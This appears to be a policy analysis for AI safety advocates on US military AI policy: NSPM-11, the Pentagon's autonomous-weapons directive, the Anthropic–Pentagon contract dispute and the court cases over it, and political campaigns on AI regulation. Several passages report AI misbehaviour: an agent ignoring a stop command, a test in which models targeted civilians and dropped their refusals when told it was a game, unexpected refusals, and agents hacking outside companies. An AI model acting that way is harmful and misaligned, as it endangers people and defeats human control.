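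Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, takes the safety language even more seriously. He thinks the administration treats both speed and safeguards as requirements, because the government depends on AI it cannot build itself and has to find ways to trust it. In practice, Nguyen says, an agency would test a system before deployment, monitor it in use and cut it off if it went wrong. Rocco welcomed the memorandum on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*.

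EPIC calls NSPM-11's commitment to rights "lip service". NSM-25's framework listed forbidden uses and the steps agencies had to take before adopting a risky system, while NSPM-11 offers little guidance on protecting people. It bans "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", which agencies were already barred from carrying out. EPIC also objects that the memorandum refers to the privacy and civil liberties of American citizens, although constitutional protections extend to many noncitizens.

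EPIC is right that the prohibitions have gone and that an official can interpret "controllable" generously. A lawyer inside an agency could have used the old list of banned uses to stop a project, but would find that harder with four adjectives. However, NSPM-11 also orders a new policy for governing AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements, that should stay as close as appropriate to the rules for civilian agencies. Those rules require testing before use and continued monitoring for high-impact AI. A policy that followed them closely would restore part of what Biden's framework had required, though perhaps not its bans.

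The older limits were also less enforceable than the contrast suggests. Both memoranda, like executive orders, depended on officials to carry them out. Horowitz's main worry about NSPM-11 is that people won't trust this White House to carry out its language on accountability. Nguyen and Horowitz both want Congress involved, and Nguyen would put the memorandum's main safeguards into law, including the revised weapons rules once they exist.

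### Gallego's objection to the timetable

NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. In his letter of 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked whether that was enough time to study the risks. He warned, without appealing to ethics or superintelligence, that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire, or to an accident that killed civilians in a country hosting American forces. That country might then close its bases or airspace to the United States. An enemy who understood this would have a reason to cause such an accident by tampering with a hastily fielded weapon.

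This is a good argument to make to a general, who needs those bases and does not want to explain why an American drone shot at Americans. It also gives the department a reason to keep the existing tests against tampering. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June and sent copies to Michael and to Lieutenant General Stephen Marks, who led the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group. He had received no reply when he spoke to NOTUS the following week. By then he was also arguing that removing people from decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war, which officials who want more autonomous weapons are much less likely to accept.

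Others were less worried about the revision. Horowitz told NOTUS he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, and thought Congress should focus on protecting human judgment. Senator Mike Rounds, the Republican who had proposed the AGI committee, said any policy on this technology could be out of date in six months. That is a reason to revise the directive often, and also to put lasting requirements, such as the ability to stop a weapon, ahead of rules about particular technologies.

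### What the department delivered

By early December there was no public sign that the Pentagon had issued the update. The update may be late, or the Pentagon may have issued it without an announcement. Committee staff in Congress should know which, because the department must brief them when it changes the directive. Until the directive changes, the 2023 version and its safeguards remain in force, so anyone who feared that a rushed revision would remove those safeguards has no reason to mind a delay.

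The department can issue rules on AI quickly when it wants to. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed guidance on AI-assisted software development on 31 August that took effect on 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*).

Plans to use more autonomous weapons have also advanced. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department wants to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command operating by that October. If Congress does not pass the legislation the planners want, they expect Hegseth to delegate powers he already has. They describe the mission as building cheap unmanned forces quickly and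 in large numbers. The command could become one of the directive's most important users, and its staff will be easier to influence while they are still writing its procedures. Owen West, who leads the planning team, is probably a better person to approach now than whoever takes over once the command is set up.

Hegseth, acting through the NSA director, and the director of national intelligence had to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross at the White House by 3 October. It is unclear whether they did. The methods are to be published only "where appropriate", so the agencies could meet the deadline without the public seeing anything. An advocate could ask Kratsios and Cairncross for an unclassified list of the qualities the methods cover. If the list omits controllability, the agencies have left out the part of the standard most closely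 related to loss of control.

### Who would apply the rules

Even a good directive needs people to explain it to programme managers and check whether they follow it. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten posts for its Responsible AI work, including one for an ethicist. Only three were filled in February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The department reported 378 uses of AI that month. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the reorganisation.

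The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of GAO's findings, says officials blamed other priorities. During the gap, staff in four parts of the department ran into problems they thought the council could have helped with. The council still had no charter, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

By April 2026, offices had completed 35 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan, or about 55%. The department had aimed for 56% by the end of fiscal 2024 and 76% a year later (Bureaucracy Times, *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets*, 2026). The CDAO counted finished tasks but had no way to measure whether they made AI systems more trustworthy.

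GAO also asked ten military organisations about one AI system each. Four said that none of the requirements for their system matched the Responsible AI priorities, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor its output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The Marine Corps lacked Responsible AI tools that worked on classified networks. An Air Force respondent complained that suppliers' models came with too little information about their data and algorithms. However, nine of the ten organisations had at least begun to set up an oversight body. Ten systems are too few to represent the whole department.

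These problems make it harder to blame everything on the change of president. The council stopped meeting around the end of Biden's term, and the 2022 plan was the kind of detailed programme that EPIC says NSPM-11 lacks. Specific instructions are easier to check than four adjectives, but they also go undone when the people responsible lack staff or a superior who asks about them.

### Preparing for the next revision

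The department accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage. An advocate can ask when it will do so without mentioning AI safety. The CDAO's policy branch also runs "sandboxes", in which several agencies compare a real use of AI with existing policy to find gaps and safety problems. A researcher who has seen an agent ignore a stop command could offer that case for a sandbox, where staff might recognise a gap that they would dismiss if they read about it in a campaigner's letter.

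Soldiers can help make the case. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, published on the website of West Point's Modern War Institute, Ramos (2026) starts with a long firefight that his Ranger platoon fought in Afghanistan in 2009 and argues for human judgment over autonomous weapons. Officers who would ignore an AI safety group may well read his article.

For the directive itself, advocates should propose a numerical test for one of the four qualities, such as: "Before fielding, testers shall show with 95% confidence that operators can stop the system in at least 99% of attempts, including when communications are degraded." Passing this test would take about 300 attempts with no failures, or about 470 with one. At ten attempts a day, testers could complete 300 within the 30 days that Hegseth allows for new models. A lethal weapon would need a stricter figure and therefore many more attempts, most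 of them in simulation.

NSPM-11 requires the department to review the directive every year, so advocates will have regular opportunities to propose such a sentence. Officials who want fewer restrictions will have the same opportunities, so advocates who win a safeguard in one review may have to defend it in the next.

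## Setting limits through a supply contract

For about two years, Anthropic's written terms barred the Pentagon from using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Advocates had been unable to get the Pentagon to adopt these limits as policy. In 2026 the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic drop both limits. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to bar it from federal work and cut it off from every company that does business with the military.

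### From a $200 million agreement to a ban

Most of the detail comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. That July, the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon saw no security risk in Anthropic's limits at the time, and had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

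Anthropic allowed these customers more uses than it allowed the public, including offensive cyber operations. It always kept the two prohibitions, but only as contract terms. The company could not see the department's prompts or block a forbidden use, so no technical barrier would have stopped an officer from breaking the terms.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent the next three months exchanging draft wording with Emil Michael. In January, Hegseth's AI strategy required the department's AI contracts to include an "any lawful use" term.

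Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for defence. Judge Lin pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

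Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, had up to six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. On 2 March Michael described Anthropic in a memo as a hostile company. Hegseth made the formal determination the next day. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei revised contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

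### The case for "all lawful uses"

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. This was the department's usual objection to being directed by people who do not answer to voters or Congress, and it is a strong one. If every supplier could choose which lawful operations to support, commanders would have to plan around the opinions of several companies. Advocates who like Anthropic's limits should also consider that a supplier with different politics could refuse to let its model help verify an arms control treaty.

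Michael had a more practical objection. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. They may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander facing a missile attack cannot wait for someone to answer the phone. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to it.

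The government's technical argument changed as the case went on. Michael warned in a four-page memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot reach a model once the department has it, and can only offer a new one, which the department and its cloud suppliers test before use. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly train its own moral judgments into a model before delivering it.

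Unexpected refusals are harder to rule out, since nobody can yet inspect a model and list everything it will refuse to do. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. There was no sign of malice, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem, but an unexpected refusal in combat could get people killed. An early analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, found serious legal problems with the designation but agreed that Claude raised "concerning vendor reliability issues".

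However, this worry applies to every supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the worry is a better reason to test all models for hidden behaviour than to ban one. Advocates of such tests can now cite the government's own court filings.

### Unready models and outdated law

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) stressed that Anthropic supported military AI and had been the first frontier company to put its models on classified networks. He accepted that the department makes military decisions. He gave quite different reasons for the two limits.

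On autonomous weapons, Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to conduct lethal attacks without supervision, and that Anthropic knew best how its models fail. Manufacturers often state the limits of their products. An aircraft maker, for example, publishes a maximum load without being accused of taking control of the air force. But an air force can decide to exceed that load in an emergency, whereas Anthropic wanted to decide for itself whether its limit could be exceeded.

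A later test supports the concern about reliability. In Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), testers asked leading models to find people and targets in drone and satellite images. The models usually complied and often targeted civilians. Those that refused went ahead when the testers made them think it was a game. One Chinese model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, noticed apparent casualties in an image and reasoned, "that's fine, just report". These were general-purpose models, and a finished weapon would have other checks, but the results suggest that a buyer cannot rely on a model's training to enforce a limit the contract leaves out.

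Amodei argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that legislators never considered. If an agency lawfully holds far more records about Americans than its analysts could ever read, a model could read them all and assemble a profile of each person. The shortage of analysts used to protect people in part, and a promise to obey existing law does not replace that protection. Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user had intended. The department's best reply is that Congress should fix outdated laws. That is right in principle, but an agency with a capable model could start tomorrow, and Congress may take years to act.

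### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts on 9 March.

| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 provision on sensitive defence systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation and the wider ban | 8 April: refused to pause the designation |
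| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the government, 2–1 |

The 2010 provision concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a sensitive system. The secretary may exclude a supplier only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and Judge Lin found no sign that anyone had considered such measures. The provision also gave Hegseth no power over other agencies or over contractors' unrelated business. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The private talks had stayed respectful, and Hegseth threatened the designation only after the dispute reached the press. But Judge Lin did not find that Anthropic had a right to its two limits, and she wrote that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked.

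The 2018 law is broader because it covers sabotage by "any person", not only by an adversary. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that continued use of Claude posed a risk under that law. The judges had been cautious in April, when they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the supply of vital AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

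On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would accept it. The court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

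For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them. It cannot enforce the wider ban on civilian agencies' use of Claude or on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic. In early March the Treasury, the State Department, NASA and others were removing Claude or cutting off access to it, but the ban did not last long. According to reports in April, NASA and the National Security Agency were deploying Mythos, the Anthropic model that had alarmed the White House. Bessent had announced on 2 March that the Treasury was dropping Anthropic's products, but his department soon wanted access to Mythos. In September Klare found that many federal agencies were still using Claude in some form.

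### OpenAI takes the work

OpenAI announced its own deal to supply AI to the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. In an internal memo that The Information later published, Amodei wrote that the "safety layer" in the deal was "safety theater", and that much of what OpenAI and the department said about it was "just straight up lies". Amodei was describing a rival that had just taken a customer from him, so his claims need corroboration.

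Judge Lin mentions the agreement but does not set out its terms, and "safety layer" could mean very different things. If OpenAI can use its layer to block a lawful request, it has more practical control than Anthropic ever had. If the layer only repeats existing law, or the department can switch it off, the department got "all lawful uses" under a more reassuring name. An advocate comparing the two companies should ask who can change the safeguards and what happens when they block a request that the department considers lawful.

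Either way, the deal showed a weakness in limits set by a single supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. If a rival will accept the customer's terms, a refusal mostly changes which model the customer uses. The refusal may still matter if the rival's model is worse or takes months to put in place.

### What NSPM-11 demands of suppliers

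On 5 June Trump made the government's side of the argument general policy. Under NSPM-11, agencies must ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. In the Council on Foreign Relations assessment, Vinh Nguyen describes this as a ban on "kill switches".

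The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" that conflicts with its policies. This applies to the companies' work as subcontractors too. Agencies may terminate "for default", which treats the supplier as having broken the contract and can leave it paying for a replacement, or "for convenience", in which case the government ends the contract for its own reasons and normally pays for work already done.

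Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's advice to contractors, describes the memorandum as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The White House text is less clear, because it does not contain the phrase "any lawful use" and its clause on supplier control concerns what a company is able to do. By Judge Lin's account, Anthropic could not disable or change Claude once the Pentagon had it, so its old arrangement might have satisfied the clause. An official could reply that a contractual ban also "prevents use". The memorandum also does not specify how many refusals make a pattern, so a cautious supplier will assume that even a single refusal is too many.

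Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires them, and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. A supplier with a model that no competitor can match may therefore keep its contract despite a dispute. The government is trying to make such suppliers rare. NSPM-11 gave agencies 120 days to change their buying processes so they could quickly adopt models from several companies, which would reduce each company's bargaining power.

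This is a reasonable way to run a supply chain, and the rule against secret changes also helps safety, because a model that changes after testing is no longer the one the testers approved. But under these terms, a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault cannot disable the system on its own. Contracts could address this by requiring the supplier to report the fault within hours and naming an official who must decide whether to stop using the model.

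### Other suppliers

More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic after the designation, worried about being associated with the company. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. Trade associations told the court that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen, and feared the same could happen to them. Anthropic estimated that the full ban could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

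The September ruling renewed those worries. The Computer & Communications Industry Association warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widened what counts as a supply-chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Stopping entirely goes further than the ruling requires, but a contractor with one large military customer may do so as a precaution.

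Anthropic could afford to fight in two courts for months, but a start-up that makes targeting software probably could not. The start-up would have to weigh any limit against the risk of losing its main customer. The chilling effect may therefore be greatest among small companies whose refusals would never reach the news.

### Congress and the safety movement

Anthropic lost its contract terms, but the dispute pushed Congress towards the weapons provisions in the 2027 defence bill. Those provisions may be more valuable than the original clauses, because a law would apply to every supplier. The surveillance limit has made less progress. Nguyen wants Congress to write NSPM-11's ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law, but that would not address Amodei's complaint, which was about surveillance that is already lawful. To address it, Congress would have to specify which additional practices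 to forbid.

Congress also could have questioned the designation early. Hegseth had to notify several committees, and his letters did not describe any less intrusive measures he had considered. In March, committee staff could have asked for an analysis of such measures, five months before Judge Lin ruled that the record contained none.

The effect on safety advocates is harder to judge. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth mocked its "defective altruism", a reference to the effective altruism movement. Some members were delighted, and one commenter in *Department of War*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, said they had never been prouder to belong to the movement. Another warned that the movement had a public relations problem with half of the American political spectrum, and saw no reason for AI alignment to be part of that conflict. An advocate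 seeking a meeting with Hegseth's staff would have reason to share this concern.

Anthropic also found allies whom officials cannot easily call left-wing activists. Former service secretaries, former senior national security officials and the libertarian Cato Institute all supported it in the appeals court, as did employees of OpenAI and Google. The docket lists only one outside brief supporting the government, by a fellow at the America First Policy Institute. Anthropic's allies did not necessarily endorse its two limits, since someone can oppose the punishment and still think the Pentagon should choose its own tools. They would still be good people for an advocate to approach about a narrower proposal.

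### A limit the Pentagon might accept

Some of the department's objections were to Anthropic's role rather than to the limit on autonomous weapons. A company could address those objections by letting the department's own testers decide when the limit ends. The clause might read: "The model shall not select and attack targets without human approval until the department's independent testing office confirms that it meets the failure rate in Annex A." No commander would have to call the company, and officials would be applying a reliability standard, which is already a stated aim of NSPM-11.

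This would give the company less than Anthropic asked for. Hegseth could press the testing office to approve a system too soon, and the Pentagon's proposed budget cut would weaken that office. The company would need to agree on the failure rate and the test conditions with the department before signing, while the department still wanted something from it.

Surveillance is more worrying when the model makes fewer mistakes, so a failure rate would not help there. The company could instead ask the department to rule out a specific practice, such as building profiles of Americans who are not under investigation. A department with no such plans gives up little by agreeing. If it refuses, the company learns something about the department's plans before delivering the model.

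## Using public and political pressure

Advocates who cannot persuade an agency sometimes turn to people its leaders have to listen to. Hegseth can ignore a researcher more easily than he can ignore the president's voters or the senators who authorise his programmes. Public pressure suits decisions that politicians make, such as a vote in Congress or an order awaiting the president's signature. It does little to change a clause in a military directive or a figure in a test plan, because few voters will ever hear about either. It also makes officials warier of advocates, because an official who reads about a private disagreement in the newspaper will be slower to share the next draft.

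### Trump's own supporters

Conservative anger had its clearest success in 2025, when 99 senators voted down a proposed ban on state AI laws. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* gives much of the credit to popular opposition that reached senators through Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with a large following on the right, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Leicht thinks this worked because lawmakers believed that ordinary voters were angry, and the ban's supporters had no good reply. That December, negotiators dropped another attempt at a ban from the defence bill. In both cases opponents only had to block a proposal, whereas getting an agency to adopt a safeguard takes months of cooperation from officials whom the same pressure may have annoyed.

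Humans First tried to use the same voters to win a new rule. In March 2026 it was still a cross-party group, and its meeting in a New York church hall brought together an associate of Bannon and an organiser known from the left-wing Sunrise Movement. A month later it relaunched as a conservative organisation under Amy Kremer, a Trump ally who helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Kremer said that the left and right worked too differently for the original idea to succeed.

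Bannon was among more than 60 Trump loyalists who signed the group's letter of 18 May, which asked the president to test and approve the most powerful models before release. Three days later, Trump called off the signing of a much weaker order for voluntary review after Sacks phoned him. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) described this as a victory for one side of a divided base. The order Trump signed in June still made review voluntary, so the group did not get its main demand. The letter may have reminded the White House that dropping the order would also upset some supporters. But it may equally have helped Sacks, who was warning that voluntary review would turn into licensing, by showing that some of the president's most loyal allies wanted exactly that.

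Public First Action, a non-profit that favours AI safeguards, announced a $15 million project in July to win over Republicans (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). In October, Humans First published an "America First AI Policy" that included export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Visa restrictions could keep out foreign researchers, including some who work on AI safety. Advocates who want support from groups on the right have to decide which of those groups' demands to tolerate.

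Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI has stayed closer to the legislative process, although its June letter to the armed services committees probably came too late to shape the Senate committee's rules on autonomous weapons.

### Employees and chief executives

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building better AI. The request was fairly modest, because a government can help develop such tools without yet agreeing to slow down. It also addressed the worry about China, since an international arrangement could apply to rivals too. But Forlini reports that in September Trump quickly rejected the idea of an international slowdown.

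Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slower pace in September, after AI agents had hacked into outside companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also called for slowing down, according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). Trump replied on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reported. Fifteen days later, he and company heads signed the accord on audits and internal controls. The hacks, the polls and the coming election all gave him reasons to sign, so it is impossible to say how much the executives' appeals contributed.

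In November Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law requiring frontier companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Officials are right to be wary of this, because Anthropic can afford resident evaluators more easily than a small competitor can. But the waiting period would mostly slow Anthropic and its largest rivals, because very few small companies have a model strong enough for it to apply.

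### What voters support and what they vote on

Most Americans say in polls that they want AI rules. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. A poll of Republican voters published the day after the cancelled signing found that 79% wanted the government to test models before release and 87% wanted it to be able to block dangerous ones. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules, released that poll, so a sceptical official may discount it. Forlini cites a September Politico poll in which 63% thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

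However, a voter can tell a pollster they want tests for frontier models and still choose a candidate because of petrol prices. The 2026 midterm elections gave some indication of which issues mattered more to voters, and campaigns on both sides had money to research the question.

Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor, roughly a quarter of the total, in which advertisements attacked technology companies or called for holding them to account. From 2020 to 2024, the group had found only two comparable advertisements by Democrats and their allies. Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies and wants candidates to copy this approach. However, most of the advertisements linked data centres and technology companies to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington, and only some warned about the dangers of AI, which suggests that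 safety was not the main attraction.

The two main networks of AI super PACs (committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) disagree about how to regulate AI. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

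Much of that money went to one Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written a law on frontier AI safety, the RAISE Act. Bores had been trailing well behind, and the attack initially boosted his campaign, according to Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. Public First then spent almost twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him. The two networks spent $21.3 million on the race, about 42% of their total spending on primaries, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result provides little evidence of what voters thought of the issue.

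After that race the industry grew cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to competitive general election races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same night voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Altman had already said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

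Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. But they were not clearly a victory for safety advocates, because most of the Republicans backed by either network also lost. This leaves fewer Republicans who owe a favour to a group seeking allies in both parties on the armed services committees.

The change of control in Congress may be the most useful result for advocates. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers. From January they will chair the committees that write the defence bill and question Hegseth, although his department will still answer to a Republican president. Most Democrats promised voters nothing about military AI, though many promised something about electricity bills. Advocates have until the committees start drafting in spring to interest these members in tests of weapons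 and models.

### The campaign against "doomers"

The administration's supporters had been preparing a reply since 2025. That November, Sacks wrote that public distrust of AI came from a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of organisations that effective altruist billionaires had funded with $1 billion. Effective altruism encourages people to direct their money and careers to wherever they estimate they can do the most good, and some of its largest donors think that means preventing AI disasters. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces the $1 billion figure to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned about AI catastrophe.

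In September 2026, after the executives' warnings, the Trump administration publicly attacked effective altruism as the ideology behind AI safety. The defence department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on social media. Emil Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian", as Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, covered the wider effort to present effective altruists as the enemy. In a memo that circulated in the White House at the time, a political adviser to Trump who did not work there accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families", a reference to its interest in animal welfare, according to Curi and Caputo.

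Forlini notes that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the campaign began. AI agents were also causing alarming incidents in the same weeks, so this does not prove the campaign backfired. The campaign's effect on officials may matter more. A programme manager at the Pentagon now knows that the department has publicly named a movement as its opponent and that one of its most senior officials calls the movement dangerous. Accepting a briefing from a group funded by that movement takes some courage, even if the subject is as technical as failure rates.

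Anthropic had already run into this problem months before the memo, when some of its staff asked whether Amodei could meet Trump. Officials discouraged the idea, because they thought Trump would find Amodei "a little too weird". Anthropic could still reach Bessent and Wiles because the government wanted its models, but a campaign group has nothing comparable to offer.

### Which charges are accurate

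Sacks is right that a small number of donors pay for much of the work on catastrophic AI risk. Weiss-Blatt found that Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, was by far the largest. But her total of more than $1 billion covers not only campaigns but also efforts to study or reduce the risk, including technical research, some of it at AI companies. The conservative Bull Moose Project's larger figure of $5.9 billion over six years also includes left-of-centre political causes and general grant-making, so it is an even worse measure of spending on AI advocacy.

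The claim that this money created the public's distrust is much weaker. Sacks pointed out that 83% of people in China and only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. But the two countries differ in many ways besides donations. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the dangers the donors talk about.

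Sacks and his podcast co-hosts also suggested that the warnings of September 2026 were a coordinated "psyop" connected with the election. The recent break-ins by AI agents are a simpler explanation. The memo put Amodei at the foundation of effective altruism, but Forlini traces the movement to two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, in 2009. Amodei's company does have close ties to the movement. Scribner cites reporting that there were many effective altruists among Anthropic's early staff and funders, and the husband of its president, Daniela Amodei, once led a philanthropy concerned with AI safety. Both Amodeis say they are not effective altruists. That may be true, but their own beliefs are a separate matter from who funded and staffed the company.

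As reported, Humans First grew out of a project at the Center for AI Safety and had early money from Open Philanthropy. Jordan Schachtel, a conservative publisher, described it as a repackaged regulatory programme. *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion* (Curtis, 2026) repeated the accusation in July on Townhall, a conservative site. Kremer replied that Dustin Moskovitz, the billionaire behind Open Philanthropy, had not given to the Center for AI Safety for several years, that Humans First was independent by the time she joined, and that it had taken no money from him. If so, he does not control it now. Bannon and Kremer also held their opinions long before anyone funded Humans First, so it is hard to see them as a front for the left.

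This history could also cause trouble for the Frontier Security Institute, which the Center for AI Safety set up too. An official who has read about Humans First may wonder whether the institute also promotes the center's agenda under another name.

The other side has also been secretive about its funding. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog group alleges this broke federal disclosure rules. Anthropic has been more open, announcing that it was giving millions of dollars to a non-profit associated with Public First on condition that none of it was spent on elections. Even with that condition, the gift can free other donors' money for campaigning.

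*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, a POGO report, quotes Steinhauser's complaint that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That was an exaggeration, since the report's total of $7.5 million in quarterly lobbying by three companies included Anthropic's spending, and Public First had just spent heavily in New York.

American law generally lets political non-profits keep their donors' names private, but an advocate who works with security agencies would do better to list every major funder, past and present, on the first page of a briefing. Officials will look up the funders anyway. Leicht reported in 2025 that senior officials were already tracking the safety movement's funding and dismissing advice they could connect to its main donors.

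### Whether to build a movement

Leicht warned in February 2025 against "politically poisoned wins", in which an advocacy movement gains a law but damages its reputation. Broad state AI bills and alliances with environmentalists against data centres were among the temptations. If a clumsy state law later drove start-ups out of business, opponents would blame the safety movement, and a Republican official would have another reason to ignore its advice on something more important.

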